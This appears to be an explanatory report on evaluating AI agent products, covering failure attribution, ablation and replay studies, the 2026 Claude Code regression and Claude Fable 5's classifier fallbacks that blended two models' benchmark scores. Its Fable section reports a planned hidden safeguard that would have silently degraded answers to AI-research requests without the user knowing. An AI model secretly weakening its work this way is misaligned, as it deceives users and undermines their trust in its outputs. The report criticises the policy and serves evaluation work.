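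The only obvious error in the log is at the payment system, three steps after retrieval returned the wrong document, but the payment system worked as designed. Correcting the document, the critic's verdict or the tool call would have been enough to save the run. Under the Who&When definition, the earliest such error counts as the cause, so the label would be retrieval.

Chen and colleagues use a different rule. If a later component is meant to catch an error and misses it, they attribute the failure to that component, because the run could still have been saved until then. They would probably attribute this failure to the critic. That makes sense if the critic could have caught the error, but this one had only the old policy to check against, so improving its prompt would not have helped. A developer can see this only in a log that includes the critic's input.

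In *AgentEval* (April 2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu tried to measure how often errors spread like this, using 450 cases from three business workflows, for customer service, data analysis and document processing. Their software maps which steps use the output of which others, and GPT-4o scores each step. When a step fails, the software counts the failure as inherited if a step that fed into it also failed, and as a root cause if not.

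Of 847 failed steps, 535 (63%) were counted as inherited. The true share may be lower, because the rule counts any failure that follows a failed step as inherited, even if the later step made its own separate mistake.

On 150 cases that experts had labelled, the software found the right root cause 72% of the time. The same judge without the map did so 38% of the time, and pairs of experts agreed 81% of the time. These workflows averaged only four to six steps, so the 72% isn't comparable with results on Magentic-One's long logs. On runs from τ-bench and SWE-bench, accuracy was between 52% and 61%.

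Guo and colleagues also replaced the supposed root cause with a correct output in 30 failed runs and had the judge score the later steps again. The scores improved in 26 runs. This supports the diagnoses, although a better score doesn't prove that the task would have succeeded. One diagnosis led to the repair of a bug that cut off text during policy retrieval. The bug had caused 23% of the customer-service agent's failures, and fixing it lowered the agent's failure rate by eight percentage points.

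### Why separate component tests are not enough

A developer might hope to avoid all this by testing every component on its own. But small failure rates add up quickly. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

If ten steps each succeed on 95% of requests and their failures are independent, all ten succeed on only about 60% of requests. In real pipelines failures are not independent, so the 60% is unreliable. The actual rate could be as low as 50%, if no two steps ever fail on the same request (10 × 5% = 50% of requests fail), or as high as 95%, if all ten steps fail on the same difficult requests. Testing each step separately can't show where in this range the product falls.

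The range also assumes that each step is as reliable in the product as in its own test. The correct calculation multiplies the first step's success rate by the second step's success rate on requests where the first succeeded, and so on. It doesn't measure how a step handles a bad input. The shop's critic might pass 95% of its tests when it has the current policy and still approve nearly every draft based on the old one. A product can also be more reliable than the calculated rate, because a critic that catches a bad draft can save the request even though one step failed.

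### Ablation and replay

Ablation measures a component's average effect over many tasks. Anthropic has used it on the prompt of its coding product. Ablation requires control over the configuration and enough tasks to detect a difference, but not detailed logs. It can show how much the critic raises the success rate, but not what went wrong in a particular failed refund.

Replay tests an explanation of why a single run failed. The tester restores the system to its state just before the suspected step, changes that step and lets the same agent continue. Because agents behave differently from run to run, the second attempt might have succeeded without the change. The tester therefore also needs to continue from the same point with nothing changed, as a control.

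*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applies this principle in a benchmark of 62 failed runs from a simulated back office that handles refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Thirteen recent models each read the runs and proposed one replacement action at one step. The original agent then continued from that step five times with the replacement and five times with its own action.

In the control, the software picked a step at random and changed nothing, and 27.7% of the continuations still succeeded. Without a control, a tester could have mistaken these successes for repairs. The best model, Grok 4.7, had a success rate of 55.8%, 51.3 points above the control at the same steps. The differences between the 13 models could all be due to chance.

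In one of the runs, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing required content. The models proposed four kinds of change:

| Change | Models that proposed it | Successes with the change | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email (step 43) | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up one order (step 34) | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
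| Look up a different order (step 34) | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund (step 42) | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Rewriting the email almost always worked. Looking up the right order nine steps earlier may have worked too, but with so few attempts, three successes against none could be luck. A run can therefore have more than one step where a repair would succeed, and replay doesn't show which of those steps is to blame. The last proposal made things worse, so replay did rule that one out.

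Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could step in during a run, before they knew it would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs added 45.2 points when made after a failed run, but only 30.6 when made during the run. Three other models showed no clear difference. So a model's skill at explaining failures is not a safe guide to how well it will work as a product's critic.

Replay needs much more access than ablation. The tester must have the saved state, the same model and settings, and a way to edit one step. In the simulation, the software could repeat every earlier action and check that each result matched. A company can't undo refunds in a real payment system to run an experiment, so it would need a test copy of the system.

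When a model runs on a provider's servers, the tester may be unable to reproduce its random choices. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes repeating the continuation both with and without the change, then comparing success rates. It would treat a claim that something in an agent's history caused a failure as unverified unless the claim is supported by such an experiment or by a method already validated against such experiments.

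Rerunning the system doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Chen and colleagues let their log-reading model test its diagnoses by replay, step accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### Dividing the credit between retrieval and a critic

Ablation results need care when components affect each other. Suppose a developer tests all four versions of a product with two optional components and gets these invented scores:

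| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 40% |
| With retrieval | 50% |
| With a critic | 40% |
| With both | 65% |

The critic adds nothing to the base model's score, perhaps because it has no documents to check the draft against, but it adds 15 points when retrieval is in place. The final score of 65% isn't enough to identify each component's contribution, since many other combinations of effects could have produced it. Even with all four scores, the critic has no single effect, because the effect depends on whether the system has retrieval.

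Removing components one at a time from the full product can count the same gain twice. The score drops by 15 points without the critic and by 25 without retrieval. These losses add up to 40 points, although the two components together raised the score by only 25. The 15 points that depend on both components are included in both losses.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the developer could add the components:

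| Order | Retrieval adds | Critic adds |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval first | 10 | 15 |
| Critic first | 25 | 0 |
| Average | 17.5 | 7.5 |

The averages add up to 25, so they are a consistent way to divide the total gain. Each component gets half of the 15 points that need both.

The critic's 7.5-point credit doesn't predict the result of any change the developer could make. Adding the critic to the base model gains nothing, and removing it from the full product lowers the score by 15 points. A developer deciding whether to keep paying for the critic should use the 15-point figure. The credit also applies only to this model, these tasks and this pair of components, so a better search tool would change the credit for both components. The credit doesn't explain individual failures either, since the critic can raise the overall score while making some answers worse.

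The critic's credit is also subject to sampling error. If each version runs on a separate set of 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the true credit could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14. The number of versions doubles with each extra component, so ten components would need 1,024 versions. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the same averaging to the steps of a single run, which may also interact, but its validation used synthetic cases.

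### What a tester without logs can infer

Suppose an outside tester can switch off this product's search but doesn't know the product has a critic. The tester measures 65% with search on and 40% with it off, and can correctly conclude that switching off search lowers the score by 25 points. But a product with no critic and a better search tool could produce the same two scores.

If the provider sells direct access to the same base model, the tester can learn a little more by testing the model alone. It scores 40%, so the rest of the product adds nothing on average when search is off. The tester might then build a simple retrieval system around the model and score 50%. The product's remaining 15-point lead could come from a hidden critic, better search or a better prompt.

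Carefully chosen inputs can help locate a fault. To check for an outdated policy file, a tester can ask questions that the old and new policies answer differently. If the answers consistently match the old policy, the product is probably using old information, though that information might come from the model's training rather than from retrieval. The tester can then paste the current policy into the message. If the answers become correct, the model can apply the policy when it has it, so retrieval is the more likely cause. This test doesn't fully isolate retrieval, because a model may give more weight to text in the user's message than to a retrieved passage.

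None of this would show whether a critic saw the faulty draft and approved it. To find that out, the tester needs the provider to share the critic's input and output.

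## Claude Code in spring 2026: a worse product with an unchanged model

Outside testers rarely get the records they need to trace a fault, but providers sometimes publish their own findings. On April 23, 2026, after weeks of complaints that the coding product Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the problem to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected two related products, but not the API, which developers use to call the same models directly.

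### Three changes in seven weeks

| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers or acts, and Claude Code sends it with each request. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits, so the company made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box. Most users kept the new default. After further complaints, Anthropic made high the default again.

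The second change affected the record of the model's reasoning, which Claude Code normally keeps in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model on later turns. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. The cache expires after an hour without activity, and the servers then have to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that processing, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session.

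Instead, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the software also deleted the reasoning behind the current step. The model kept working without a record of its reasons, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early.

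The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 tended to write at length.

A tester's results would have depended on the day. On April 1, Claude Code had both the lower default and the bug. On April 8 it had only the bug, and on April 13 it had none of the three faults. Opus 4.7 and the length limit arrived together on April 16, so anyone who compared the new model in Claude Code with Opus 4.6 from the week before was also comparing two system prompts.

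### Why the tests missed it

In the earlier formula for a score, the first change altered the budget b and the other two altered the scaffold c, while the model m stayed the same. Someone testing Opus 4.6 through the API sets the effort level, writes the system prompt and manages the conversation history themselves, so none of the three faults could appear in such a test, however many questions it contained. An API test would still have been useful alongside a test of Claude Code, because a steady API score and a falling product score would have suggested that the problem was in the product.

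Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times. Someone who had set the effort level by hand would have noticed nothing in early March, and only people who left a session idle for at least an hour could have triggered the bug.

At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. Some staff used internal builds that differed from the public one. An internal experiment with message queues also made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested public builds. The faulty code had passed human and automated review and several kinds of software test. Anthropic took more than a week to find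 the cause.

A larger benchmark would not have helped if every task started in a new session and ran without a break. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of real work happens in resumed sessions and that the bug lowers the success rate there from 80% to 65%. Overall success falls to

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 65% = 77%.

A benchmark with no resumed sessions would still give 80%, however many tasks it had. To find the bug, a tester has to resume a session after a real or simulated idle period of more than an hour.

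This was routine for some users, although Anthropic called it a corner case. The software developer Simon Willison had 11 such sessions open when the report came out. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time in resumed idle sessions than in new ones.

### Testing the prompt line by line

Several weeks of internal testing had found no sign of harm from the length limit. During the investigation, Anthropic ablated individual lines of the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit in the April 20 release.

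Anthropic does not name the evaluation behind the 3% figure, give its number of tasks, or say whether the fall is in percentage points or relative to the starting score. A score of 80% would fall to 77% in the first case and 77.6% in the second. Anthropic also says the limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the same sentence might have a different effect in another prompt.

Running many evaluations also makes false alarms more likely. If a prompt change has no effect, 20 independent evaluations at the usual 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Anthropic doesn't say how many it ran. The drop in both models makes luck a less likely explanation, and removing one sentence is so easy that weak evidence was enough to justify it. But the 3% drop is a poor estimate of the harm the limit did.

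### How many tasks a small drop requires

Regression testing means running the same kind of test before and after a change to check that nothing has got worse. Suppose a change lowers a product's true success rate from 80% to 77%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version gets its own set of independent tasks, the number needed per version is

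n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,900.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 500 tasks per version, about the size of SWE-bench Verified, the evaluator would detect this drop only about one time in five. Finding "no regressions" in a test of that size is weak evidence that a prompt change is harmless. Showing that it is harmless requires an equivalence test like the one Gringras used.

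The number of tasks needed depends heavily on the size of the drop. A 3% relative fall from 80% is 2.4 points and would take about 4,500 tasks per version to detect. From 40%, the same relative fall is 1.2 points and would take about 26,000.

Running both versions on the same tasks reduces these numbers, because neither version can get an easier set by luck. Only tasks that one version solves and the other fails affect the comparison. If d is the share of such tasks, the number needed is roughly

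n = 7.84 × (d − 0.03²) / 0.03².

In Liu and Han's reruns of unchanged coding agents, d was typically 13%. At that level (say, 8% of tasks that only the old version solves and 5% that only the new one solves), the evaluator needs about 1,100 tasks, each run on both versions. With d at 5%, about 430 would be enough. To get d that low, the evaluator may have to run each task several times and average the results, and the extra runs partly offset the reduction in tasks. The formulas also assume that the tasks are independent, but fifty bugs from one software project provide less information than fifty from different projects.

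### What users and engineers disputed

The most detailed complaint came before Anthropic's report, from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She filed it on GitHub with data from the engineer Ben Vanik. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Vanik, 2026) analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Between early February and late March, the number of files the model read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

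Most of the fall in reading came before Anthropic's first listed change. By the week of February 16 the ratio had already fallen to 2.8, so the three faults can't fully explain the decline. On Hacker News, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team pointed to the February 9 launch of Opus 4.6 with "adaptive thinking", in which the model sets how long it reasons. Some of the decline in Vanik's logs may therefore reflect a new model rather than a worse product.

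The evidence has other limitations. The logs come from one group of projects, Claude wrote the analysis, and the user, who had been running one to three sessions at once, was moving to more than five. Vanik reports that a filter for phrases such as "should I continue?" caught 173 cases after March 8 and none before. But the phrases came from incidents during the decline, so the filter was bound to find more of them in that period.

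Cherny first told users to raise the effort setting. He then looked at sessions that already used high effort and found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an independent engineer's account of the incident, notes that Anthropic's report lists no such fault. The account suggests that the deletion bug or the lower default could have caused the fault, or that Cherny's first explanation was wrong.

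The same account describes a fourth change. One user's logs show that from March 6 most cached conversations were kept for five minutes instead of an hour, and an Anthropic employee confirmed that this was intentional. The deletion bug arrived 20 days later, so it can't have caused the change, although the account says elsewhere that it did. A shorter cache lifetime uses up a subscriber's allowance faster without necessarily making the answers worse, so a test that records only accuracy would miss it.

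Some users doubted that the fault lay only in Claude Code. Two people in the same Hacker News thread reported a similar decline when using Claude models through other companies' software. These are anecdotes, and people tend to notice failures more once they suspect a problem. Running a fixed set of tasks through the API every week since February would have tested Anthropic's claim.

Others accepted the explanation but objected to the decisions behind it. In the Hacker News discussion of *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one commenter pointed out that two of the three changes were deliberate, so the better code review Anthropic promised would not have prevented them. Another asked why the extra evaluations promised after the September 2025 bugs had not caught the new problems. A third defended the report as clear and honest. Elsewhere in the debate, a critic suspected that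 Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money rather than to shorten waits.

Communication drew the most consistent criticism. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) appeared in Fortune on April 14, nine days before Anthropic's full explanation. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), technology executive Rajesh Jethwa praised the detail of the explanation but said that developers most need notices during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause. The lower effort setting did come with a notice, but one user on Hacker News missed it and lost about a day's work.

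InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds two concerns from Reddit. One user said that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. InfoQ treats the success of that user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the workaround targeted five problems at once, so its success doesn't isolate the effect of the length limit. Other users found that Claude Code was passing some work to Haiku, a smaller model, which only the detailed logs showed. A tester without those logs could attribute Haiku's mistakes to Opus.

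### When additions break old tasks

Products can also get worse without a bug or a cut in effort. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, September 2026) tested what happens when developers keep adding to an agent's scaffold. Agents were given a growing set of tools, skills (written procedures that an agent can look up) or specialist agents that a lead agent could delegate work to. The 802 tasks came from two existing benchmarks, one of business workflows and one of more varied software work.

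The most commonly needed tools came first. Each task entered the test as soon as everything it needed was available, and nothing was removed later. At each stage, a fresh copy of the system, with the same model and no memory of earlier stages, tried the new tasks and all the old ones. Ke and colleagues then compared the final score on each group of old tasks with the score when that group first appeared.

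The largest relative falls were 5.3% after adding tools, 4.0% after adding skills and 34.7% after adding specialist agents. A chart at the start of the paper gives 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4% instead, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The 34.7% comes from a benchmark where the system passed only about 4% of tasks with the full set of agents, so a few tasks may account for much of the drop.

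An overall score can hide these losses. On the business tasks, GPT-5 in a ReAct loop passed 26.0% with only the tools each task required. With the full catalogue, it passed 30.2% but used nearly three times as many tokens. The overall pass rate rose even though scores on earlier tasks fell as the catalogue grew.

When the system failed a business task it had previously solved, the lead agent had more often stopped calling specialist agents that had been part of the earlier success than been distracted by irrelevant new ones.

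One safeguard is to keep a list of tasks the product has solved and rerun them after every update. Some will fail by chance, because the old version solved them by luck. The evaluator therefore has to rerun the old version too, or include tasks the old version failed, so that lucky gains can offset lucky losses. Ke and colleagues' main measure includes those failed tasks.

### What counts as a new version

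For an evaluator, any change to the model's input, or to how the software handles its output, can create a new version of the product. The official version number doesn't reliably show these changes. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists ten releases of Claude Code between April 10 and April 18, but the entries from April 15 onwards don't mention the new length limit. One Hacker News commenter called it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results from an older one, and asked Anthropic to at least announce such changes.

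Two copies with the same version number can also behave differently. Until a fix on April 14, subscribers who had turned off usage reporting got a five-minute cache instead of an hour-long one. Claude Code fetches "feature flags", settings that can switch behaviour on or off without a new release. In November 2026, Anthropic added an option to stop fetching them and use the built-in defaults. The gradual rollouts Anthropic promised after the incident will limit how many users a bad change reaches, but they also mean two testers may get different products on the same day.

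A saved choice of model may not last. Another November update moved some users who had selected Claude Fable 5.1 to the default Fable model, by then 5.2. Resumed sessions also need a separate test, because Claude Code now summarises some long conversations that have been left idle.

An evaluator can't safely rely on an update's description to decide whether it matters. Changes to the display seem unrelated to quality, for example, but one of them helped hide the deletion bug.

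An old score still accurately describes the configuration that was tested, but it is no longer a reliable forecast once the product changes. For example, a score for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code from April 17 describes a configuration that lasted four days. An evaluator can keep a result useful for longer by holding the version, model, effort level and feature flags constant, and by recording the date and whether sessions were new or resumed. A full retest is worthwhile after a change to the model, default effort, system prompt, tools or handling of past messages.

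Since providers don't announce every change, an evaluator also needs to run a small fixed set of tasks on a schedule. If the set has 100 tasks and 13% of outcomes differ between runs, the check would reliably detect only drops of about 10 points or more. It could catch a serious failure between full tests, but would probably miss a three-point drop like the one in the example.

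## Claude Fable 5: tests answered by two models under one name

In the Claude Code episode, the software changed while the model stayed the same, but some products switch models from one request to the next. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its safeguards passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and many of the benchmark scores published under Fable's name included Opus's answers. On one science test, Fable scored 93% if Opus's answers counted and 56% if they didn't. Another safeguard at launch weakened some answers without notifying the user.

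### What happened to a flagged request

Anthropic built two products from one set of model weights. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, mainly organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went on general release with extra classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. These covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic made the classifiers cautious, so they also flagged harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but science and security benchmarks cover these topics far more often than ordinary use does.

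When a classifier flagged a request, what the tester saw depended on how they were using the model:

| | API | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Default result | A refusal | An answer from Opus 4.8 |
| Record of the switch | In the response, if the tester had turned on fallback | In a separate log event |
| Effect on an unprepared tester's score | Refusals count as failures | Opus's answers count as Fable's |

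*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that testers who used Claude Code had to search its logs to find out which tasks Opus had worked on. The answers did not show whether Opus had been involved.

API refusals are also easy to miss. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives as a successful response with a field that gives the reason, so software that checks only for errors won't notice it. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, Inspect, warns that a refused task typically scores zero and looks the same as one the model tried and failed. Inspect can report refusals as errors instead, and it records which model produced each response.

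Turning on fallback in the API complicates testing in other ways. If a classifier stops Fable partway through an answer, Opus continues from the partial text when the API is streaming the answer, and otherwise starts again. After a fallback, the API can send later turns of the same conversation straight to Opus for about an hour. Those turns have no marker for a switch, because Fable never declined them, so a tester who counts markers will undercount the answers from Opus. The usage record is more reliable because it lists every attempt by every model. If Opus is overloaded, the API returns the refusal instead, so heavy traffic can lower a score.

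According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers that trigger a fallback check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Two runs of an identically worded task may therefore involve different models if the agent opens different pages. In a team of agents, only the agent that receives the refusal moves to Opus. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that usage statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs.

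### How testers scored the flagged tasks

Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, counted Opus's answers as part of Fable's score. Fable came first on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, with 64.9 points. Opus took over in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus took over 9% of the time, and Fable scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8 alone.

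Some of that 53% comes from Opus's answers. If Opus answered 46% of the flagged questions correctly, about the same as its score on the whole exam, those answers contributed roughly 4 points (0.09 × 46%). Counting the refusals as failures would then reduce Fable's score to about 49% and its lead over Opus to about 3 points.

A blended score is a reasonable forecast of the results a customer will get if they have fallback turned on and ask similar questions. It doesn't measure Fable alone, because a better fallback model would raise the score without any change to Fable.

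Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also used Opus as a fallback, but Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted refusals as failures. The overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, Fable's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

The two GPQA scores are more informative together than separately. The difference between them, 37.62 points, is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly, so Fable must have refused at least that many. It can't have refused more than 44.44%, because it answered 55.56% correctly itself. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore at least

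55.56 / (100 − 37.62) = 0.89, or 89%,

and could have been as high as 100%. This fits with the 94.1% that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5, which has the same weights, on the whole test. The score of 55.56% mostly shows how often the product answered. That is still useful to a chemist who plans to use the API without a fallback, because such a user would get correct answers to only slightly more than half of these questions.

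Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, took a third approach. A centre at UC Berkeley co-leads it, with funding from Snorkel AI. The evaluators ran Fable in Claude Code and separated the tasks that Fable completed alone from those on which Opus did some or all of the work:

| System | Tasks Fable completed alone | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 22.8% | 22.0% |
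| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 15.8% | not reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |

On the tasks where Opus had stepped in, the pass rate was 17.6%. Comparing all systems on the tasks Fable completed alone is fairer than comparing Fable's score on those tasks with another model's full-test score, because every system then faces the same questions. But the result applies only to tasks that did not trigger the classifiers.

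The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The evaluators said Fable refused about 35% of tasks. If Opus had helped with 35% of tasks, the overall pass rate would be 0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%. The reported rate of 22.0% implies that Opus helped with about 15%, so the 35% figure probably measures something else.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, published no verified score for Fable because it didn't want to hand over its private questions. Anthropic required all Fable users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days.

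*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made direct measurement of Fable's capabilities impossible. That is about right for outside testers on the flagged topics, but too strong elsewhere. For example, no fallback occurred when Andon Labs tested Fable as the manager of a simulated vending-machine business, so all the behaviour recorded came from the underlying model.

### The same weights with and without safeguards

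Anthropic could make a comparison that public testers couldn't. In the system card, the safety and capability report published with a model, it gives results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of 89 command-line tasks. All three models used the same scaffold at high effort:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5 (Opus took over in 20.9% of trials) | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

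This is close to an ablation of the safeguards (g in the formula for a score). The safeguards lowered Fable's score by 3.7 points. If they had no effect on the trials without a fallback, the whole drop came from the other 20.9% of trials, where the success rate must have fallen by about 18 points (3.7 / 0.209).

That is much more than Mythos's overall lead of 5.3 points over Opus. Mythos may have its largest advantage on the tasks that trigger the classifiers, or Opus may do worse when it takes over another model's unfinished work. Luck could also explain part of the gap, since there were only 89 different tasks. A comparison between trials where Opus took over and trials where it did the same tasks from the start would help separate these explanations.

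The effect was negligible on SWE-bench Verified, where Mythos scored 95.5% and Fable 95%. Anthropic published no Fable score for ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of work. A blended score would have been entirely Opus's result, reported under Fable's name.

Anthropic's main tests of harmful behaviour used Mythos 5 without the new safeguards and found it about as willing to assist misuse as Opus 4.8. In a smaller set of about 440 investigations, with the classifiers and fallback in place, Fable appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus, but Opus took over in more than half of those conversations. The classifiers therefore probably account for most of the improvement, and a developer using the model without them couldn't count on it.

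### Why 42% on SRE Bench is not Fable's ability

Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.1, on September 1, 2026. Flagged requests went to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports both scores and the number of tasks that used a fallback, so readers can calculate how often each group of tasks succeeded.

The effect was largest on SRE Bench, where 195 of the 262 tasks involved a fallback. Fable scored 22.90% when those tasks could earn credit and 10.69% when they all counted as failures. In numbers of tasks, that is:

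- 22.90% of 262 = 60 solved in total
- 10.69% of 262 = 28 solved without a fallback
- 60 − 28 = 32 solved with a fallback

| | Tasks | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 67 | 28 | 42% |
| Fallback | 195 | 32 | 16% |
| All | 262 | 60 | 23% |

Fable alone could score far from 42% on the whole test, because the 67 tasks it completed without a fallback are not a random sample. They are the tasks on which no classifier flagged anything the model read or wrote. They may be easier than the flagged tasks or involve different skills. They may also be shorter, since longer runs give the classifiers more material to check.

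The published results alone place the score Fable would get on the whole test without classifiers anywhere from 11%, if it would fail all 195 flagged tasks, to 85%, if it would solve them all. For example, they fit equally well with Fable solving 20% of the flagged tasks, for a score of (28 + 39) / 262, or 26%, and with it solving 60% of them, for a score of (28 + 117) / 262, or 55%.

The 16% isn't a score for Opus either, because Fable may have done part of the work before a switch, and two versions of Opus served as fallbacks. Even for tasks like the 67, the 42% is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 54%.

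Running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks would show how much of the gap comes from the tasks. If Opus also solved about 42% of the 67 tasks Fable answered and 16% of the other 195, the difference in tasks could explain the whole gap, and Fable would have shown no advantage. If Opus solved only 20% of the 67, Fable would be the better model on that kind of task. Measuring Fable alone on all 262 tasks would require a version without the classifiers.

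Fallback matters much less when it is rare. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI recorded it in 23 of 267 tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with credit for those tasks and 79.03% with them counted as failures, so it solved 211 of the other 244. Without fallback, its score would lie between 79% and 88%, depending on how many of the 23 it solved itself. Readers who know the number of fallbacks can therefore tell that the Terminal-Bench score is a reasonable guide to Fable, unlike the SRE Bench score.

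### A safeguard that left no trace

The first version of the Fable 5 system card described another safeguard that would give testers no sign it had been triggered, such as a refusal or a log event. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing specialised chips. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

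Anthropic said the safeguard might work by altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) or fine-tuning a small number of parameters. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The launch announcement described the other new classifiers but not this safeguard.

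Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable would speed up other developers building equally risky systems, possibly with weaker protections. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes a later statement in which Anthropic explained the secrecy. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it to find its limits. A hidden one could cover a narrower set of requests and launch sooner, with very few false alarms.

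The policy drew strong objections within hours, some of them about its secrecy. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else. As a result, he argued, the technology would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, thought the policy would slow scientific progress. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument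 that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Anthropic ended the secrecy the day after the launch, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and revised the system card on June 11. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that this would temporarily cause more false alarms. The restriction itself stayed in place, and Willison wrote that dropping the whole category would have been much better.

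The hidden version would have been much harder for an evaluator to deal with than a fallback. A general test might have missed it. If 0.03% of requests are affected, a test of 500 typical requests has only about a 14% chance of including an affected one. But in a benchmark about training language models, most requests might be affected. Fable's score would have been too low, while every record showed that Fable had answered. An evaluator could easily have concluded that the model was weak at AI research, when the safeguard had caused the low score.

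The safeguard could also have caused unusual errors. Anthropic says early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which an outsider might have mistaken for a defect in the model. To detect a well-made hidden safeguard, an evaluator needs access to a version known to lack it, or the developer's account of what the product does.

### Later versions and other products

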